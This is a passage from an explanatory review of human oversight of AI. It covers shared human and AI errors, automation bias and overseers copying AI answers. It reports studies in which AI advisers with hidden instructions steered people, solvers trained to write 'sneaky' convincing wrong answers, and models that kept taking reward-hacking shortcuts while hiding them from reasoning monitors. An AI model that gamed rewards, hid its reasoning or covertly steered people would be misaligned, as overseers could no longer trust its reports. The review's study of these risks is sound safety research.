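|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes on activations | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Same model family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |

Probes shared about a third fewer errors with people than text answers did, almost entirely because they made fewer mistakes, which reduced the overlap expected by chance. Their mistakes were no more independent of people's mistakes, with an error correlation of 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for text answers. The probes also had the advantage of training on correct labels, which the text answers did not have.

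Pairing models from different families made their errors more independent, lowering the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 across all pairs. But shared errors hardly changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with the type of probe in the table and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another type. The table's family rows leave out two of the five families because each contained only one model, and those models were less accurate than average. Among the other three families, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.30, and shared errors fell by about one percentage point. That drop in shared errors was no longer clear when the team compared only models of similar size.

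Individual pairs varied much more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more by measuring a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models. On average, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the errors made by the more accurate probe in a pair.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring how often two models make the same mistakes normally requires correct answers, which an overseer may not have. Gorbett and colleagues therefore used the test described earlier, in which two models must share an error if they both accept two claims that contradict each other. The rate at which this happens is a minimum for how often the models share errors, and it was reliably above zero for most pairs of models.

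For text answers, the minimum that could be proved without labels accounted for 71–98% of the shared errors, depending on the collection. This was partly because the models tended to say "yes" and so accepted contradictory claims. After adjustment for this tendency, the minimum accounted for 30–78% of shared errors for text answers, compared with 5–77% for probes. In three collections, 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their adjusted answers were false, and at least 2–11% could be proved false without labels.

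Consistency tests cannot prove that people and AI systems rarely make the same mistakes, because they miss shared mistakes that a model makes consistently. They detect the fewest mistakes in models that developers have trained to be consistent, since these models rarely contradict themselves even when they are wrong.

The team then trained a detector to rank the claims both models accepted by how suspicious they were. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, the best version ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on the kind of claims it had trained on, but only about 65% of the time on new kinds. A score based only on how close the probes were to changing their verdicts ranked the error higher 77% of the time with one type of probe and 71% with the other. Reading both models' activations worked no better than reading one model's. A more accurate probe did best, at 90%.

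An organisation could use such a ranking to decide which agreements a person should review. However, the experiment may understate the problem because the models judged fixed claims instead of one another's writing, where errors may be more correlated. The models also answered without reasoning first, so the figures may differ for checkers that reason step by step.

### Do different concepts bring different errors?

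There is some evidence that they do. Xu and colleagues found that vision models with more similar representations made more similar mistakes, and in the study of photographs, people and models gave different kinds of reasons. But shared concepts are only one possible cause of shared errors, which can also come from hard cases, faulty answer keys and a shared tendency to answer "yes" or "real". Amoei and colleagues note that a model trained on medical text may learn the habits of thought that mislead doctors. This could happen even if the model represents the cases differently than doctors do.

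Hard cases alone could account for the correlations of about 0.3 between people's errors and models' errors. In the earlier example, a radiologist and a program struggled with the same tenth of scans and shared 27.4 errors per 1,000. Their errors had a correlation of 0.35, even though on any given scan an error by one did not make an error by the other more likely. That correlation could arise either because the tumours barely showed or because both were looking for the wrong feature, and a program with different concepts would help only in the second case.

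A low correlation between human and AI mistakes is also ambiguous. It may reflect different concepts, or lapses by a tired radiologist that are unrelated to how she groups tumours.

Studdiford and Lupyan went beyond correlation by altering a model. They identified components that responded mainly to the things in a scenario, such as a painting or a mountain, and others that responded mainly to relations, such as north or south. Switching off the first group made the model's answers less like people's than switching off the second group or a random selection did. This suggests that what a model represents affects which errors it makes. But switching off the first group also tended to reduce accuracy more, and disabling components is a poor way to imitate a model that has learned different concepts.

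A better experiment would compare two models with the same accuracy and training data that group cases differently, and count the errors each shares with the same overseers. The main step is making a model less similar without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues consider an open problem. Researchers could also change the overseers' concepts. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts learned to choose more of its moves, and a follow-up could test whether they also became more likely to overlook its mistakes.

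## Does an overseer stay independent after seeing the AI's answer?

Most of the error counts so far come from people and AI systems that judged the same cases separately. In practice, an overseer often sees the AI's answer before settling on her own, which creates another source of shared errors. When she and the AI make the same mistake, both may already have been prone to it, for example because both judge tumours by their edges. Or she may have copied the AI's mistake on a case she could have judged correctly alone. Giving the AI different concepts can make the two less prone to the same mistakes, but it doesn't stop her from copying the AI's.

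### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching and judging for oneself. The idea comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and much of the early work was on aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the program left unmarked. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy patient because the program marked a harmless spot.

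According to *Black Box Warning*, Skitka and colleagues argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to work through all the information they have. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, as summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). They linked automation bias to complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little, and explained both by how people divide their attention. On this account, a busy overseer checks less carefully wherever a machine seems to be checking for her.

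A reliable system may be harder to oversee than an unreliable one. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more of a system's failures when it failed more often. But even then, they noticed fewer than people who did the task by hand.

The same aid can prevent some errors and cause others. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students near the end of their degrees prescribed drugs for nine invented patients. With correct computer alerts, the students overlooked 38–47% fewer prescribing errors than they did with no alerts. With incorrect support, they overlooked 25–33% more, and they accepted false alerts (commission errors) at rates of 52–66%.

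### An agent that took sides at random

It is hard to show that someone has copied an AI when both might have reached the same answer anyway. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, got around this by choosing the AI's opinions at random. Their trial, which the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026, involved 50 professionals who estimate causes and effects from data. Each spent about an hour with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, assessing an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

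| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only those enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Expand the programme | End it |

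A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For each participant and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The German site KIberblick reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that no participant suspected the agent's views had been assigned.

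On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, versus 50% expected by chance. Many had probably not formed an opinion before hearing the agent's, since on 39% of decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But even participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's disagreement raised the switching rate by 53 percentage points.

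The participants' own accounts gave little sign of this. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A manager who read such a report would probably think the analyst and the agent had reached the same view separately.

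The agent had a smaller direct effect on the recommendation itself. Favouring one recommendation over the other shifted participants' choices by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent may have influenced the recommendation earlier, through the four analytical decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

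Both options were defensible, so the trial measured influence rather than error. People may defer to the agent more readily when they can see that neither choice is wrong, and some participants may simply have found its arguments convincing. Participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The task used synthetic data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

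### What copying does to a check

A simple model shows how much copying could matter if an overseer treated an AI's errors the same way. Suppose she copies the AI in a share c of cases and otherwise judges as if she had not seen its answer. With two equally attractive options, she would agree with it in half of the cases she judged herself:

agreement = c + (1 − c) × 0.5

An agreement of 86% gives c = 0.72. Now suppose she and the AI each err on 10% of cases. Whenever she copies, she misses any error the AI has made. Otherwise, she misses only the errors they would have shared anyway:

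missed errors = c × (AI's errors) + (1 − c) × (errors shared beforehand)

If her errors and the AI's were independent beforehand, both would be wrong on 10 of every 1,000 cases. Copying at c = 0.72 raises that to 72 + 2.8, or about 75, so she would catch 25 of the AI's 100 errors instead of 90. The last column starts from an error correlation of 0.3, roughly what researchers found for doctors and language models.

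| Share of cases copied | Missed per 1,000, independent beforehand | Missed per 1,000, correlation 0.3 beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 37 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 46 | 62 |
| 0.72 | 75 | 82 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

Copying also reduces the benefit of using an AI whose errors differ from the overseer's. Replacing an AI whose errors correlate with hers at 0.3 by an equally accurate one whose errors are independent prevents 27 missed errors per 1,000 if she never copies, but about 8 at c = 0.72.

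Adding overseers may not help much if they all use the same AI. When the agent in the trial had no assigned opinions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so it would probably push many analysts the same way. Two people who each copy the same answers at c = 0.72, and otherwise err independently, have an error correlation of 0.72², or about 0.52. By the earlier formula for a panel of judges, a group of such people, however large, would count as at most about two independent judges.

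The model assumes that an overseer copies the AI's wrong answers as readily as its right ones, but experiments in which the correct answers were known suggest that she often doesn't. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw the answers of an AI system called CORA and could revise their own. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician switched to CORA's answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). This percentage is lower partly because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. In both experiments, participants recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, which overseers often don't do.

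Copying can also do more good than harm. In the dermatology study, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as CORA's help corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right ones wrong. But an overseer whose job is to catch the AI's errors fails at that job whenever they copy a wrong answer.

Persuasion becomes more dangerous when the AI's aim differs from the user's. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four solutions to a money problem or an emotional one before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option by about five to eight times, and more than three quarters of participants still called them helpful, so a friendly impression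 is a poor test of an AI's aims. The participants were choosing things like fitness trackers, so trained overseers might resist better.

### When a reliable system fails

An overseer who copies a reliable system may hope to notice if it stops being reliable. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, tested this in a trial with 48 physicians. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, the physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues.

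The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. In the last block the AI was wrong every time, so each correct answer meant rejecting its advice, and the physicians still did that more often than not. At the start they did worse than the AI and would have gained by trusting it more, but by the last block they seem to have trusted it too much.

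Some of the physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. This requirement, a form of cognitive forcing, did not improve performance. In the last block, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first, though with so few physicians the gap may be due to chance.

Other results on judging first are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that when people make single decisions, forcing methods such as asking for a judgement first have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. It also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such methods failed to reduce the bias in judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Judging first exposes a disagreement but doesn't settle it, and a physician who is unsure what she heard may well adopt the AI's answer.

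The heart-sound trial tested one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do. A slower decline might be even harder to notice, though it would do less damage at first.

### Do readable reasons make copying more likely?

Reasoning that an overseer can follow should help them find mistakes, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Early studies seemed to show that explanations improved decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people alone detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, the AI with 87%, and the two together with 75%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not it helped them judge its answers.

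Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants. They had 1,626 people classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative, or answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. But adding explanations helped no more than just showing people the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

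Newer experiments with language models point in different directions. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them, together with a model's answers. Half of the answers were wrong. The rates at which people accepted right and wrong answers follow from the accuracy figures in the paper:

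| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument written afterwards for the answer | 75% | 58% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The table supports this better for the arguments than for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only about 2. Each condition had 25 participants and about 100 judgements of each kind of answer, so differences of a few points could be chance. Even so, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers in every row.

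More worryingly, physicians in the dermatology study accepted CORA's answers more often when its citations seemed to support them, even when the answers were wrong. CORA showed its sources, and physicians rated whether each one supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and a physician was wrong, the physician switched to CORA's answer 77% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, the physician resisted CORA's answer in only 8 of 23 cases with apparent support, compared with 23 of 25 without it.

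Physicians had reason to trust the citations, because CORA was right on 93% of questions where they judged that a source supported its answer and on 66% of the others. The study does not show that the citations caused physicians to switch to wrong answers, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign support at random. If a wrong answer was plausible for other reasons, physicians might have both rated its support favourably and changed their minds.

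Explanations helped most in an experiment on verbal logic. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people LSAT questions with AI answers, 60% of which were right. With explanations from a language model, people agreed with 89% of the right answers, up from 63% when they saw only the answer. When the AI was wrong, they found the correct answer 48% of the time, up from 28%. Explanations by human experts, which came from Bansal and colleagues' study, helped less.

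The results differed for visual puzzles, in which people had to infer the missing panel of a design. Participants recovered from only 16% of the AI's errors when they saw a language model's explanation, compared with 38% when they saw the probability the AI gave each option. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. In a smaller experiment with similar puzzles, 27 people saw the AI's answer and then an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. The explanation then made them more confident without changing their accuracy.

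These results make sense if reasons help when checking them is easier than solving the problem. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only under that condition. A reader can check a step in a verbal argument without solving the whole problem, but to check a verbal description of a visual pattern, she may have to work out the pattern herself. A radiologist who reads "ragged edge" can check it by looking at the edge. If the program instead cites an article she has no time to read, she gets another reason to agree but no practical way to check it.

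Familiar concepts should therefore make overseers less likely to copy the AI's answer when they help overseers test a claim quickly, but could make copying more likely when they only make the claim sound right. This is an inference, because these experiments varied whether people saw an explanation and what kind they saw, not whether it used familiar concepts.

### People who discount the machine

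Overseers also reject good advice. On the visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's answers reached 50% accuracy even though the experimenters had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. Those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to change it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. A physician who ignores a model stays independent of it, but she may keep her own mistakes when the model is correct.

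Some apparent deference to machines is deference to any answer that comes first. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had 1,339 Greek teachers review a piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers got work that deserved 8 and others got work that deserved 2, so the mark was always wrong, and a list showed which of the five answers were correct. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI.

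| Existing mark | Average distance from the fair mark, human label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

A teacher who left the mark unchanged would be 3 points from the fair mark. Even with a human label, teachers still ended up on average about half that distance away when the original mark was too harsh, and nearly two thirds when it was too lenient. The AI label made a clear difference only for harsh marks, where the distance was 22% larger than with the human label after adjusting for differences between the teachers. For lenient marks, the distance was slightly smaller with the AI label, but that difference could be chance.

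Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect on harsh marks mainly to teachers' views of the AI's competence. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the grader only after choosing a mark, and on average they rated the AI as less able than a human colleague. The experiment does show that scepticism about AI is not enough to make people correct it, since these teachers were on average unwilling to let an AI grade, yet corrected its harsh marks less than a colleague's.

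### Losing the skill to disagree

Overseers with more expertise seem to check the AI's work more. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took a data-science hiring test with an AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even if this left them less time to finish.

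Using AI may gradually erode that expertise. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: as a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this now applies to people who supervise AI agents. They cite research linking sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking and less vigilance, and reports from programmers who feel distant from the code they have to review. They add that people who learn a task with an agent may never acquire the skills to check the agent's work. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence is early or self-reported, so it doesn't show how fast overseers lose skill or how much practice would prevent the loss.

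Copying an AI's answers can hide a decline in the overseer's own skill. Suppose a radiologist and a program each make 100 errors per 1,000 scans when working alone, and she copies the program's answer on 72% of scans. If her own error rate doubles to 200 per 1,000, her total with the program rises only from 100 to 128, because most of her answers are the program's. A hospital that measured only her assisted work might not realise how much worse she had become at judging scans alone.

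A radiologist who has spent years examining the spots that a program marks may also learn to look for the same features and overlook the same tumours, even when the program is off. Hiding its answer until she has given hers would then no longer make her errors independent of the program's. Researchers could test for this by comparing the unaided errors of radiologists who trained with different programs.

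## What happens when training pushes an AI toward its overseers' concepts?

Overseers can come to think more like the AI they check, and developers can also train an AI to think more like its overseers. They might reward it for grouping cases as people do, for writing reasoning that people can follow, or for giving answers that people approve. These rewards would teach a program that reads mammograms to group two ragged masses together as a radiologist would, to write a justification she can check quickly, or to make recommendations she accepts.

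Only the first kind acts directly on the program's concepts. A program could learn to write about ragged edges, or to recommend what she would, while still judging tumours by texture 41.

### Fitting a model to human similarity judgements

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, fitted vision models to the odd-one-out judgements in the THINGS database. A model's choice depends on how similar it finds each pair among the three pictures. If S is the similarity of a pair, the probability that the model treats pictures a and b as the closest pair, leaving c as the odd one out, is:

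exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc))

Suppose a dog and a wolf score 2, the dog and a fish score 1, and the wolf and the fish score 0. The model then picks the fish as the odd one out with 67% probability, the wolf with 24% and the dog with 9%.

The team first made a teacher model by learning how to stretch, rotate and shift a large vision model's representations so that its probabilities for the possible choices in each set of pictures came close to people's. They aimed to match how divided people were as well as their most common choice. The teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of new sets. Because people disagree with one another, no model could be expected to exceed 66.7%.

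Human judgements are expensive, so the teacher supplied the rest. It gave its own probabilities for 10 million sets of three photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and the team trained other vision models to reproduce them. They tested the results on new human judgements of three kinds, where guessing would score 33%:

| What the pictures required | Agreement with people before | After | Agreement among people |
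|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Comparing things within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Spotting the picture from another category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The test compares models with the majority's choice, which smooths out individual quirks, so models can score higher than people do when compared with one another. The biggest gains were in broad comparisons. Before the fitting, one model represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed lizards nearer to other animals.

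The fitted models also became more accurate at ordinary tasks. When they learned new categories from one labelled picture of each, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Their accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to get wrong and people find easier.

### Do the errors become more human too?

A model fitted to agree more closely with its overseer about which things are similar may also make more of the overseer's mistakes, but the evidence that similar representations go with similar errors is mixed.

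The gains on ImageNet-A suggest that fitting removes some errors that people would not have made, which alone would raise the error correlation. Suppose an AI and its overseer each make 100 errors per 1,000 cases and share 37 of them, a correlation of 0.3. If fitting corrects 30 of the AI's errors that the overseer would have caught, the correlation rises to 0.39. She now catches 33 of 70 errors instead of 63 of 100, but she still misses 37. Fitting would make oversight worse only if the AI also picked up new errors from people, so the number of shared errors is a better measure of its effect on oversight than the correlation.

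The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. For the broad comparisons, its correlation with the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. An overseer may find such a model easier to work with because it is unsure about the same cases she is. But its uncertainty may not alert her to cases where she is confidently wrong.

The fitted models also grew more similar to one another, so fitting both an AI and its AI checker to the same human data may make the checker less independent of the AI. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement has flaws and that perfect alignment may not be desirable. They released their models, so other researchers could compare each model's errors before and after fitting with people's errors.

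### Why partial alignment can be worst

Slightly increasing an AI's alignment with human concepts can make it worse at learning from few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, explain why by treating teaching as communication over an unreliable channel. A teacher sees a new object that the student can't see, and describes it by answering questions such as "Is it closer to the dog than to the fish?" The student uses the answers to place the object among things it already knows.

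If teacher and student disagree about a fraction ε of such comparisons, that fraction of the answers will mislead the student. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is:

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1/C:

| Comparisons on which they disagree | Answers needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.9 |
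| 30% | 8.4 |
| 50% | no number is enough |
| 70% | 8.4 |
| 90% | 1.9 |

At 50% disagreement, the answers carry no information, but at 90%, a student that knows about the disagreement can reverse every answer and be right nine times out of ten. Learning should therefore be easiest at both extremes and hardest in the middle.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. They found a U-shaped relationship between alignment with people and the ability to learn from few examples, with the most and least aligned models doing better than those in between. Robustness to unfamiliar images followed a similar pattern. On ImageNet-A, the five models most aligned with people averaged 60% accuracy, the five nearest the average alignment 10%, and the five least aligned 31%.

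The theory may not explain the models at the low end. A network whose concepts were unrelated to people's would disagree with them on about half of the comparisons, which puts it at the bottom of the curve. To do well as the theory describes, it would have to disagree on nearly all of them. The experiment also measured each model's distance from the average model, not from 50% disagreement.

A simpler explanation is that some networks have useful concepts that differ from people's. In the experiment, a small classifier learned the new categories from each network's representations. It could use any grouping that separated the categories, even one no person would recognise. The BEiT family of models had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so its design or training may explain both.

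Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that developers who can get only a little human data might do better to avoid alignment altogether. The models that Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted mostly improved, though, so a dip isn't inevitable. The curve also describes how well a model learns, not how well people can oversee it. A radiologist could teach a very unaligned program a new category with a few labelled scans and still be unable to follow its reasons.

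In some fields, human concepts may be the wrong target. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give the example of protein folding, where a model needs to match the physics. They also found that alignment measured on photographs of everyday things was a weaker predictor of learning on pictures of clothing, and weaker still on handwritten digits. A hospital would therefore need similarity judgements about mammograms, preferably from radiologists.

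### Training for reasoning that a checker can follow

Developers can leave a model's concepts alone and train it to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

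The team then added a much smaller AI checker and repeated two steps over several rounds:

1. The checker learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The solver practised two roles. In the helpful role it earned a reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the checker, and in the "sneaky" role for solutions that were wrong and convinced the checker.

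The sneaky role gave the checker practice at finding subtle errors. Over successive rounds, the checker became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the helpful solutions were as legible as the original model's and more often correct. But the solver was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

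Legibility to a small model therefore carried over to people. But as the sneaky solutions became harder for the small checker to catch, people also caught fewer of them. This result comes from a pilot study that the researchers consider potentially flawed, but if it holds, the checker and the people were missing some of the same things.

The checker's size also mattered. The method worked with checkers trained using between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 as much computation as the solver. Training became unstable with a checker ten times smaller than the smallest of these. A checker as large as the solver did not become more robust, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a solver can more easily simulate the mistakes of a checker that resembles it, though poorly chosen training settings may also explain this result.

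A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), tries to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the job between two models. One solves the problem, and the other learns to translate the solution into a form that a checker can verify. The solver doesn't change during this training, so it loses no accuracy. The translations appeared more legible, but the researchers left testing with people to future work. They also suggest that part of the earlier solver's loss of accuracy may have come from having no chance to reason privately before writing its proof.

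A translation is enough when readers can check the written solution without knowing how the AI reached it, as they can with a mathematical proof. But a radiologist who reads a translated justification for recalling a patient also needs it to match the AI's actual reasoning.

### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

Training pressure on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

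Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the figures for solutions and for unmentioned shortcuts cover the same cases, 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. An overseer who searched the reasoning for words that signal a shortcut would have thought the problem was shrinking.

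This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. But in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used one language model to check another's reasoning for cheating on programming tasks, then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. With light training, the agents became more capable and better behaved, but heavier training taught them to keep cheating without revealing it in their reasoning.

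Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to avoid the problem. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports small experiments in which researchers penalised a model for admitting in its final answer that it had cheated. The admission disappeared from its reasoning too, perhaps because the same network writes both. A separate translator model might avoid this, since training it to write clearly would not change the model that solves the task.

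### Predicting the overseer instead of the truth

The third kind of training rewards an AI when a person approves of what it has done, and people can approve by mistake. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes mistook a hand in front of the ball for one that had grasped it, and their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour.

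Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe a deeper version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would look normal, but the AI might represent the theft internally, so its overseers want to train it to answer "Is the diamond still there?"

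Training could teach the AI to report what it knows about the diamond, or to work out what a person watching the footage would believe and report that. Both habits give the same answer in every case that people judge correctly, so we can't use those cases to tell which one the AI learned.

Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. Suppose a radiologist labels 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. A program that labels every scan correctly will match 900 of her labels, while one that predicts her labels perfectly, errors included, will match all 1,000. Training that rewards matches therefore favours the second program. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded solvers only for convincing a checker, some fell below 20% accuracy before the checker became harder to fool.

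An AI that knows its overseer's concepts well can predict her more easily. If the radiologist judges by ragged edges, a program that represents raggedness as she does can predict that she will pass a smooth tumour as harmless. A program that uses only texture 41 would first have to learn her concept. Knowing her concepts helps a program predict only the errors that follow from them, and not, for example, that she will miss a ragged tumour because a phone rang. But shared concepts also make honest reporting easier, because the program needs less translation to tell her what it has found.

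### Can training favour the truth?

Honest reporting may be simpler to learn than predicting what a person believes, because the AI has already worked out where the diamond is and predicting the person's belief takes an extra step. Developers could therefore encourage honest reporting by penalising complicated or slow ways of answering. Christiano and colleagues considered such penalties and found possible counterexamples. As an AI's picture of the world diverges from a person's, translating that picture becomes harder, while predicting the person may stay about as hard. This is an argument for shared concepts, since they keep the translation short.

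Developers could also train only on cases that people can judge reliably. In the example above, this would remove the 100 wrong labels, which favour predicting the radiologist's opinion over detecting tumours. Both would then fit the training data equally well, and the program's behaviour on hard cases would depend on which it had happened to learn. Adding biopsy results for tumours that the radiologist misses would favour detecting tumours, because those results don't depend on her opinion.

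Lang and Forré propose modelling the overseer's beliefs openly and using the model to correct her feedback. They assume that she rates behaviour by adding up the features she believes it has, each multiplied by how much she values it:

rating = sum over features of (believed strength × value)

Suppose an evaluator rates a video 10 because she believes the robot hand in it is near the ball and has grasped it. She rates another video 2 because she believes the hand is only near the ball. Being near is therefore worth 2 to her, and grasping adds 8. If the hand in the first video had not grasped the ball, a developer who knew what she believed could correct that rating from 10 to 2.

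This fails if her beliefs don't vary enough. If she believed that every hand near the ball had grasped it, developers could learn from her ratings only that the two features together are worth 10. Lang and Forré prove that the values can be recovered when her beliefs cover every combination of features that can occur. Developers don't need her exact beliefs if a linear translation compatible with those beliefs connects their model's features to hers. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large AI models to supply such features, but their work is theoretical. The correction also requires someone or something to know whether the hand really grasped the ball.

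### Learning from a weaker supervisor

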